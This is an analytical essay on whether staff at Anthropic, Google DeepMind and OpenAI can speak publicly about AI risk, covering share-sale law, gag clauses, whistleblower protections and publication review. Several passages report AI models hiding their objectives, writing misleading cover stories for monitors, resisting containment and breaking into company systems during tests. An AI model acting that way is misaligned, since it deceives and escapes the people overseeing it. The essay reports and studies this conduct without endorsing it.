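Politicians responded to the posts within days. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing the following week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump who wants AI to advance faster, said that Anthropic's share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty. He noted that some people saw the affair as hype ahead of the companies going public, and argued that governments should step in either way.

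So the words of a safety-branded lab's staff can reach legislators. It's unclear whether they changed policy, since the ban was only proposed and the share sale went ahead. The posts also followed a summer in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which would have given governments a reason to act even if Coxon had never resigned.

Anthropic had already faced heavier penalties from Washington over a different matter, its refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After that refusal, Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War then designated it a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district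 court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. By June, Fortune (2026) had counted two federal blacklistings and asked whether investors had allowed for them. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading lab that had declined to sign an open letter to Washington organised by Nvidia's chief executive.

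These disputes show that a lab's stand on safety can do it serious political harm. But executives took those stands, and the Pentagon dispute was about what soldiers and officials could do with Claude. Researchers' estimates of extinction risk played no visible part in it. A researcher might still keep quiet to avoid adding to a feud, though if Hubinger felt that pressure in September, he spoke anyway.

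### The law on talking before a share sale

The stronger reason to expect silence that month was legal. The US Securities Act of 1933 bars a company planning a public share sale from offering the shares to the general public before it files a registration statement. After filing, and until the sale, the company may make written offers only through an approved form of prospectus. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that builds investor interest. If a company breaks the rule, the regulator can delay the sale, and buyers may have a year to demand their money back. Google ran into this problem in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders shortly before its listing, and the company ended up reproducing the interview in its prospectus.

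The rules allow some kinds of speech before a sale of shares. Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned sale in a bare notice, and Anthropic (2026) used it on 1 June. The notice gives no price or number of shares and states that it is not an offer. Companies may also keep publishing the ordinary factual information they have always given customers and talk privately to large investors. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relays a report of such meetings in August with Anthropic's chief financial officer. The draft submitted in June was confidential and did not count as a filing, so the company was still in the first and strictest period when Coxon's former colleagues posted in September.

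A post saying that the product might kill everyone is unlikely to be a sales pitch, so the rule fits it badly. A second legal duty favors disclosure, because a prospectus must not mislead investors or leave out facts that matter to them, and buyers can sue if it does. Once the head of alignment science had said publicly that there was no plan for superintelligence, Anthropic could hardly publish a prospectus that ignored the subject. Duprey (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, framed the affair at the time as a disclosure question for the regulator about what the confidential draft contained. Palihapitiya, a technology investor, thought the answer could cause the whole offering to fail.

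Lawyers often ask everyone to say as little as possible during this period. No such instruction to Anthropic's researchers has come to light. The restrictions reporters found applied to the banks. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes four-person teams and six-month bans on working for rivals. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a mock risk factor warning that employees could post freely and might leave if the company stopped them. This is satire, so it shows only that at least one financial newsroom thought the researchers were free to speak.

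Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect frank talk inside the company. An article by 董 on a Chinese financial site, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股*, cites a July report in The Information that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell their shares on schedules fixed in advance. Such plans usually apply only to executives. But Amodei tells staff so much, in long talks twice a month and in blunt messages on the company's chat system, that they risk accusations of insider trading whenever they sell. Fixed schedules would let him keep sharing that much. They would also stop a researcher from timing a sale around a public warning, which would remove one reason to doubt the warning. Anthropic had not decided when the report appeared.

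### The prospectus and the sale

Anthropic made its prospectus, the S-1, public on 26 October. Its best-known sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and goes on to say that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity if developers don't build and run it with proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full, along with Anthropic's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round them. In the filing, Anthropic says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

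These are damaging statements for a company to make about itself, but the famous sentence is weaker than Hubinger's post. Hubinger, an employee writing under his own name, said that "we" believe AI could kill everyone. The company was legally liable for what it wrote, and said only that people inside and outside it have raised concerns, with a condition attached.

The filing also warns that the company's positions on safety and its executives' public remarks could bring political backlash, and Nolan counts Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. This is the clearest confirmation of the first half of the claim, because Anthropic itself told investors that speech could cost it money, though it was referring to executives. It is unclear whether the September posts prompted the filing's warnings. Gizmodo reported in August that the prospectus would dwell on public hostility to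 AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described the existential warning on 29 September. Lawyers could have added that warning in response to Hubinger, or it could have been in the draft since June.

After the filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that risks like these needed more scrutiny before the public's savings were exposed to them. The company's disclosure drew criticism in Washington, as its researchers' posts had.

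Anthropic listed on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That closing price valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

The first-day rise can't show that candour cost nothing. It measures the gap between the price the banks set and the price buyers would pay the next morning, and banks usually set the offer low. Any discount for the September posts would already have been in the $83 offer price. It is better to compare the outcome with earlier expectations. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), published two days before Coxon resigned, cites prediction-market odds of 88.5% on a listing by the end of October and about 60%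 on a first-day value of at least $2 trillion. The listing came nearly three weeks after the end of October, and the first-day value was about $240 billion below $2 trillion.

That is compatible with the posts having been expensive, but it is very weak evidence, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. In the ten weeks after the market set those odds, investors also saw audited accounts for the first time, the Pentagon ruling and several new models from competitors. Still, a small percentage effect could go undetected in these numbers, and 1% of the company at its offer price was about $15 billion. The sale does rule out Palihapitiya's forecast, because investors bought the shares after reading the warning, which the staff put more strongly than the company did.

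### Product news and safety news

People who say that Anthropic's words move markets are often thinking of its products. In February 2026, shares in several software firms and legal publishers fell sharply after Anthropic released tools that could do part of the work those companies sell. Investors can act on news like that by selling shares in the firms that will face a new competitor. An extinction warning is harder to trade on, because no choice of shares would help if it came true. Such a warning could still lower Anthropic's value by making strict regulation more likely or delaying a release.

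Analysts normally separate such effects by comparing a company's share price movement just after an announcement with the market's movement over the same hours, and by excluding days with other relevant news. They can't do this for September because Anthropic had no public share price. The shares of other AI companies don't help much, because on the day Coxon posted, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough and told them it had started training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

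Anthropic's shares have traded only for a short time since the listing, and too much has happened at once to tell what moved the price. Nolan wrote on 28 November, after six days of trading, that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that a group including Nobel and Turing prize winners published a statement on the eve of the listing calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". On the day of the listing, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. An alarming report about unreleased models followed on 24 November. New shares also often fall after the initial excitement, and nobody has yet worked out how much of the drop, if any, came from worries about safety.

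### The same warning from Google

A month before the posts, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said that the risk of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing. She also said it would be irresponsible for the company not to talk about existential risk. No senator seems to have called a briefing about her remarks. They were reported in Fortune's careers section, in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026), which also covers Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036.

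Google DeepMind had made a stronger statement in April 2025, in a 145-page paper on AGI safety led by Rohin Shah, with company cofounder Shane Legg as a coauthor. The paper calls it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and gives existential risks, those that "permanently destroy humanity", as clear examples of severe harm. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, put the quoted phrase in the headline. The response came mainly from specialists. One called the effort admirable but insufficient, another said AGI was too vague an idea to evaluate, and Google's spokesperson responded on the definition. That same week, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander drew widespread attention on social media, so the public was evidently willing to read about AI catastrophe, though not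 in a long technical paper from Google.

Warnings caused uproar at the safety-branded lab and little reaction at the large firm, as the attribution argument predicts, but differences in what was said and when could also explain this. Hubinger gave a number, a deadline and an admission that his employer had no plan, while Ibrahim refused to give a number and the DeepMind paper did not explain how AGI might cause extinction. Hubinger's post also benefited from the attention to Coxon's, which drew more than 150 million views in about two days. He wrote it on social media during a row about AI models breaking into companies, whereas Ibrahim was answering a careers reporter's question in August.

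Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is a more useful comparison. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Outsiders have more reason to take his words as Anthropic's position than anyone else's, and his figure was more than twice Hubinger's minimum, though "badly" is vaguer than extinction. If Anthropic's brand alone made such warnings alarming, his should have caused alarm like that of September 2026, but it came nowhere near it. Fortune (2026) makes a similar observation about Coxon, noting that more senior and better-credentialed people had said the same thing at least four times since 2023, but that the reach and the political mood had changed.

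Anthropic's safety brand probably added to the press attention. Axios called Coxon's departure particularly striking because people saw Anthropic as the cautious lab, and a safety chief agreeing with a departing colleague makes a better story at a company that sells itself on safety. But a Google researcher who had posted Hubinger's exact words that week would very likely have made the front pages too. Nobody at Google seems to have posted anything similar, which could mean that they had less to say or that Nanda was right about the press office.

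### Mission or marketing

The posts are poor evidence that attention makes Anthropic's researchers quiet. Two of them spoke unusually plainly for staff at a major lab, and at an especially bad time for their employer. One explanation is that the company was set up to have researchers who speak this way. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it largely because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and according to Nolan's November article, most of the early staff came from the AI safety community.

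This explanation may apply less each year. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relays a report that Amodei was worried new hires were not joining for the mission, a much milder claim than the title suggests. With more than 5,000 employees, the company can't consist mostly of people who have spent years thinking about extinction. Hubinger is one of those people, and Nate Soares singled him out in 2025 as someone who spoke plainly and kept his job. His case is weak evidence of what a recruit from an ordinary software firm would dare to post.

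The rival explanation is that Anthropic benefits from frightening people. Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing" before the share sale. Kahn gives the commercial version of this charge some support in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reporting that the company's safety focus was helping it win large corporate customers, who want a supplier they can trust. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk for five years with little downside because doing so set it apart, and that this changed only when a prospectus attached legal liability to such talk.

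But a claim that the industry may end the world doesn't obviously help a company's reputation for careful products. A company that wanted the post as advertising would also have left out the sentence about having no plan. Anthropic's spokesperson responded by talking about strong safeguards and did not repeat the 10% figure, which is how companies usually behave when an employee has embarrassed them. The prospectus says the returns on safety spending are unclear. Hubinger had also been saying such things before there was a share sale for him to help.

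An older, political version of the charge came in October 2025, when Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit one company, here by scaring legislators into passing laws that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark described his fear of AI. Amodei replied in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He pointed out that a California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

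The exemption answers the part about startups well, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic gains in some other way from being the company that legislators consult about danger. A complaint from the opposite side makes Sacks's theory harder to hold in its simple form. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mikhail Samin accuses Anthropic's leadership of lobbying to kill and water down regulation. A company can hardly be spreading panic to get strict laws while working to weaken them, though it could want laws of its own design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked bill drafted by the company that was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz also credits the company with taking bold stands even though it lost a lot by doing so.

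The lobbying theory applies at best to the company, and it explains the researchers' posts badly. Its most prominent proponent used those posts to demand a halt to Anthropic's share sale. The marketing and lobbying charges do establish that general alarm is weak evidence of candour at Anthropic, because a reader can always find some way the company might profit from it. Admissions about particular products, decisions or bosses don't have this problem, and Anthropic's named employees have made far fewer of them.

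### What employees say only without their names

Some of those admissions appeared in Axios on 24 November, five days after the listing. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, or thought executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

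OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The report and the September posts together suggest a limit on what staff will say under their own names. Hubinger and Marks could say publicly that AI might kill everyone, that nobody knew how to prevent it and that commercial pressure drove the companies on. Mills's sources withheld their names when describing what particular models had done and what they thought of the people in charge. These statements are more specific than a probability of extinction, and they would do a company more direct harm. Nolan's account of Anthropic's struggle to keep its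 safety culture as it grew also relied on five unnamed people, three of them former employees.

The evidence doesn't show that this limit is tighter at Anthropic than elsewhere. Mills does not say how many of the sources came from each company, some were outsiders, and the article does not cover Google. Confidentiality duties would explain much of the anonymity at any firm. Money may explain some of the rest. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected the listing to make many of the staff millionaires, if not billionaires, on paper. If fear of losing that money has kept them quiet, more of them should start to speak under their own names once they have sold their shares. The listing has also added a reason for silence that did not exist in September, because an unpublished fact about a model that Anthropic can't control may now be inside information.

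## What employees are allowed to say

What contracts, company policies and the law let employees say without penalty (formal permission) can differ from what employees believe they can safely say (felt freedom). People keep quiet about things no rule forbids, and they sometimes break rules that nobody enforces. An employee who speaks to a newspaper anonymously may be avoiding a breach of contract, or may only be guessing at how the employer would react. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who defied her contract with Google DeepMind in October 2026, said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that people's perception of the boundaries differs from the real boundaries.

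Press coverage often confuses two kinds of contract term, as The A.V. Club does in its headline *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, covers secret information, such as an unpublished test result, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if every fact in it is already public. If a company drops its non-disparagement clause, a former employee could call its safety work inadequate but still couldn't publish the secret test result behind that opinion. Nearly all technology companies have confidentiality terms, so the contracts at these three differ mainly in how they treat criticism.

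### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 3 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had contracts forbidding them to criticise Google publicly, even after they left. The contract the newspaper saw set no end date for this duty, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the report. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed how many people have the clause.

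The clause came to public attention through Liguori, who worked outside the safety team on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, not because she feared that AI would turn on humanity. She had first tried to object internally. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, a senior manager refused to let her discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles on internal channels, and said that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. Neel Nanda had recommended internal channels for blunt opinions about AI risk, but Liguori's experience suggests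 that how freely employees can speak there depends on the subject.

She resigned on 20 October and spoke to the BBC. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the interview, in which she said that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, partly because she thought that "talking about facts is not criticizing". A court might disagree, since a contract can define disparagement broadly enough to include true statements. Breese reports that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but saw the risk of being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies as a different matter.

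Her former colleagues then checked their own contracts, and many found the same restriction. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, where some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Two current employees spoke anonymously to the Post. One said that if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

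A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson added that Google had recently removed the ban on criticism after employment from its contracts for new staff, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force a change. The timing is consistent with this, although Google may have changed the new contracts before she resigned. Existing contracts have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and the protesting staff want Google to amend those too.

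The demand to remove the clause is reasonable. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights, at least towards someone who has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw the promise for the future by giving notice. A researcher deciding whether to publish a critical essay in 2030 would much prefer that the clause no longer existed.

Neither concession does much for people who still work at Google. The new contracts reportedly lift the ban on criticism only for after employment ends, so on paper a British researcher at Google DeepMind presumably still can't criticise a release without resigning first.

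In practice, Google has tolerated a good deal of criticism from current staff. More than 600 employees signed an open letter in the spring opposing the Pentagon deal, and several attacked it in the press or on social media, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Liguori, while still working at Google, told Bloomberg under her own name that management had responded to staff concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. There seem to be no reports that Google disciplined her for this. In 2024, however, it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices over the Israeli contract. Google said they had disrupted work, while organisers said some had only been bystanders. Employees who remember those dismissals might not be very reassured by the distinction between protest and disruption.

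The clause explains less of the silence at Google than it seems to. Some people discovered it in their contracts only after Liguori left, so it can't have kept them quiet before then. Others did know about it, because Google employees told the BBC that their contracts made them afraid to speak about AI safety. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reports, citing the Post, that few people at Google had joined calls to slow AI down, which came mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a call for the whole industry to slow down hardly disparages Google. The need for approval before interviews, or fear of losing influence, could explain the difference just as well. So could a difference of opinion, since Rohin Shah and Nanda are both more hopeful than many who are calling for a slowdown.

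DeepMind once barred its staff from publicly discussing the risk that AI could cause human extinction, according to Vishal Maini, a former press officer there. Maini was at DeepMind in 2018, when he co-wrote an introduction to AI safety with its safety team, so the ban probably dates from around then, some years after Google bought the company. In 2011, before the purchase, DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg had told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The ban must have ended by May 2023, when Legg, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim signed the public statement on extinction risk.

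Maini's account is one person's recollection, but a press officer would have been well placed to know of such a rule. The account also counts against the embedded-team argument, because a company that expected outsiders to ignore its researchers would have had no obvious reason to ban the topic. Perhaps the company worried more about looking eccentric than about Google's share price, since few newspapers took extinction from AI seriously at the time.

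### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of people who left

OpenAI used to have harsher terms than Google's. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. They also had to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

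Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and that it was releasing them from the promise, unless the company had made them the same promise. Later that year, it published a policy on how staff could raise concerns. There seem to be no reports that the old terms have come back.

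A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked people to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, confirmed part of this. The company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish wrote that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against former staff who raised safety concerns.

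In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise about non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Any such clause it offered would have to leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed. This is a clearer written promise than Google has made, though Anthropic can amend the policy whenever it chooses. It also covers only safety concerns, so a clause might still bar a former employee from criticising, for example, how the company treats its staff.

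| Company | Who had the clause | What a critic could lose | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Departing staff, until May 2024 | Vested equity | Released most former staff and promised not to cancel equity |
| Anthropic | Staff leaving with severance pay and some staff outside the US, until mid-2024 | Severance pay, or money in a lawsuit | Removed the terms from standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones over safety concerns |
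| Google DeepMind | Some British staff, during and after employment | The job, or money in a lawsuit | Promised not to enforce the clause against leavers and limited it in new contracts |

Google DeepMind, the embedded team's employer, now has the most restrictive known terms of the three. This may be partly because so much of the company is in London. American labour law protects most employees below management level when they act together over pay and working conditions, which can include public criticism. An American employer therefore risks breaking the law if it puts a blanket ban on criticism in an ordinary employment contract, and has more reason to offer departing employees severance pay in exchange for silence. Anthropic's admission about its contracts outside the United States fits this explanation. The reporting on Google DeepMind concerns Britain, so it is unclear whether the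 company's staff in California have the lifetime clause.

The difference in country does not explain the timing, however. Anthropic began removing its terms two weeks after the OpenAI scandal, before Habryka's public accusation. McCandlish cited the company's mission, and a company that advertises its concern for safety would have looked bad if it had kept them. Google DeepMind's British contracts came under comparable scrutiny only in the autumn of 2026, more than two years later. This supports the objection that a small team in a large firm is easier to silence because fewer people are watching, though it is only one case.

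### Who signed the Right to Warn letter

The OpenAI affair led 13 current and former employees of AI companies to publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. This public appeal allows a rough count of who felt able to speak. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to let staff voice concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They argued that if all these routes failed, a company should not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about a risk.

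| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The only current employee to sign by name was Nanda, of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Someone defending the embedded-team argument could say that the researcher at the large firm signed openly while those at a more exposed company did not.

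One signature can't establish a pattern that would have disappeared if a single OpenAI employee had added a name. Nanda said when he signed that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He wanted any company trying to build AGI to earn the public's trust, and thought a protected right to warn was a first step. Signing was much easier for him than it would have been for an OpenAI employee, whose signature would have looked like a comment on a scandal less than three weeks old. Nobody signed as a current Anthropic employee, but the letter may simply have spread among people who knew one another, since 11 of the 13 signers came from OpenAI.

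The OpenAI signatures are better evidence of the effect of leaving. Five of the seven former employees gave their names, but none of the four current employees did. OpenAI had just released most of its former staff from their promises, so the main formal restriction had probably gone when the other two former employees withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers or about friends who had stayed.

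Later evidence of how free employees feel to speak is similarly patchy. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. A current employee there said some colleagues doubted they could change such a big company, a reason for silence unrelated to punishment. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks posted under their own names, while some of their colleagues talked to reporters only anonymously. No survey has asked employees of all three companies the same questions about what they think they can say. Journalists' sources are a poor substitute, because people who feel free to talk have no reason to ask for anonymity, and those most afraid may never contact a reporter.

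### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Legislators have since filled part of this gap. A researcher's protection now depends on the country, their job and who receives the information.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts or policies to stop such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's own rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50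 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, which excludes most of the company. It protects their reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues in a similar role with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them what is happening to their reports.

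Safety researchers therefore have a legal protection that most of their colleagues lack. It depends on their work, not the size of their team, so a safety researcher in Google's California offices has the same protection as one at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have qualified.

American securities law could protect staff who raise safety concerns better at a safety-branded lab than at other companies. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to federal regulators, Congress or a supervisor. This rule clearly covers Anthropic's staff now that the company has listed, and it has covered Alphabet's for many years. But the report has to concern something that would matter to investors. Anthropic's prospectus discusses safety at length, so an employee who found that it misdescribed the company's safeguards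 would have a plausible case. A similar misstatement about safety work at Alphabet might not matter enough to shareholders to qualify, because the company makes most of its money from advertising.

British law is broader than California's in some ways. The Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect a worker in any job who discloses information about a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other things. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows this and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Disclosures to the employer or an approved regulator have the fewest conditions. A worker can also go to the press in some circumstances, such as after raising the matter with the employer, if the worker believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably overall. Any contract term, including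 Google's lifetime clause, is void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure.

This is why the DeepMind employee could suggest that Google might be unable to enforce it. But the protection does not cover all public criticism, as Radar Digital notes. Jornal 24 Horas reports that the researchers knew about the law but still feared a lawsuit. A worker cannot be certain whether a disclosure qualified until a court or tribunal decides, which may be long after the employer has stopped paying them.

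The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, and an employer can't make them sign these rights away. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, including the European Commission's AI Office. The directive normally protects going public only when those reports have produced no proper response or the danger is imminent. It probably covers only a small part of the workforce at these companies, because their largest offices are in California and London.

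### A lawful project that a researcher thinks is dangerous

An invented case shows how these rules work. A researcher tests whether AI models can escape human control. Her company plans to let a new model design and run its own training experiments overnight, without anyone approving each one. No law forbids this. Based on her tests, she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a system working this way will escape within five years and kill a great many people. She tells her managers, who disagree and go ahead.

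SB 53 probably protects a safety researcher in San Francisco whose tests suggest that a model could escape control. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, the law covers it, and her test results make the danger specific. She can send the results to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it or use her contract to stop her. But the law doesn't protect her if she posts them on X, which would probably also break her confidentiality agreement. A colleague who trains the model and has read the same results may have no protection even for writing to the attorney general, because California's general whistleblower law mostly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

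In London, the result depends partly on the word "likely". The Employment Rights Act covers information showing that someone's safety "is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penson*, a case about a suspected breach of employment law, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A one-in-ten chance falls well short of that. She could answer that the company is endangering people now, as a driver with bad brakes endangers passengers before any crash. It's a good argument, but no tribunal seems to have tested it on a forecast about AI. If it succeeded, the lifetime clause could not stop her, and her earlier complaint to her managers might also allow her to go to a newspaper, which the Californian law would not.

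A researcher in Paris would need to point to a breach of EU law. Even if the project itself is lawful, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. She might reasonably believe that her managers failed to do this when they dismissed her results, and report them to the AI Office on that basis. She would be protected even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds when she made the report.

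She might instead leave out the test results and write only that AI may kill everyone, that her company has no plan to prevent it and that the race should stop. Whistleblower law would then do little to protect her in any of the three places, because tribunals and regulators look for information about a particular wrong or danger, and she has mostly offered an opinion. California also limits employers' power to punish political activity, which might cover her demand to stop the race. For her other claims, she would depend on her employer's tolerance, as Hubinger did when he posted much the same thing in September.

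## What the companies let their researchers publish

Employees at AI companies who are free to voice an opinion may still need permission to publish the evidence for it. They get it through publication review, the internal approval a research paper or post needs before release. Typically, a researcher sends a draft to managers and to colleagues in other departments. These reviewers look for trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and claims that could embarrass the company. They can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or reject it.

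Some refusals to publish are justified. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on breaking a safeguard may teach people how to break it. For *On closed-door AI safety research*, a trainee on the MATS programme asked current and former staff about publishing. The trainee adds that future models learn from public text and might pick up bad behaviour from papers that describe it. The trainee also lists less respectable motives. A company may not want to publicise a problem it can't solve, or a safety technique it finds too expensive to use. Often researchers just don't have time to write their work up. When no paper appears, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applies.

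A count of papers can't measure candour. Suppose researchers at one firm write 100 safety papers in a year, five of which would harm the firm, and reviewers stop those five. Researchers at a smaller firm write 40, also including five harmful ones, and publish them all. The first firm publishes 95 papers to the second's 40, even though it suppressed all the harmful ones. Approval rates can mislead too. After a few years of refusals, researchers at the first firm will probably stop writing such papers, and the approval rate will rise from 95% to 100% although they are no freer to publish. The best evidence therefore comes from people who saw papers held back.

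### DeepMind's stricter rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind had described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look bad beside its rivals.

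Keeping an invention from competitors is ordinary business and has little to do with candour, but holding back an unflattering comparison would stop a researcher from making a specific claim against the employer's interest. Google had already faced a similar accusation in the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper on language models.

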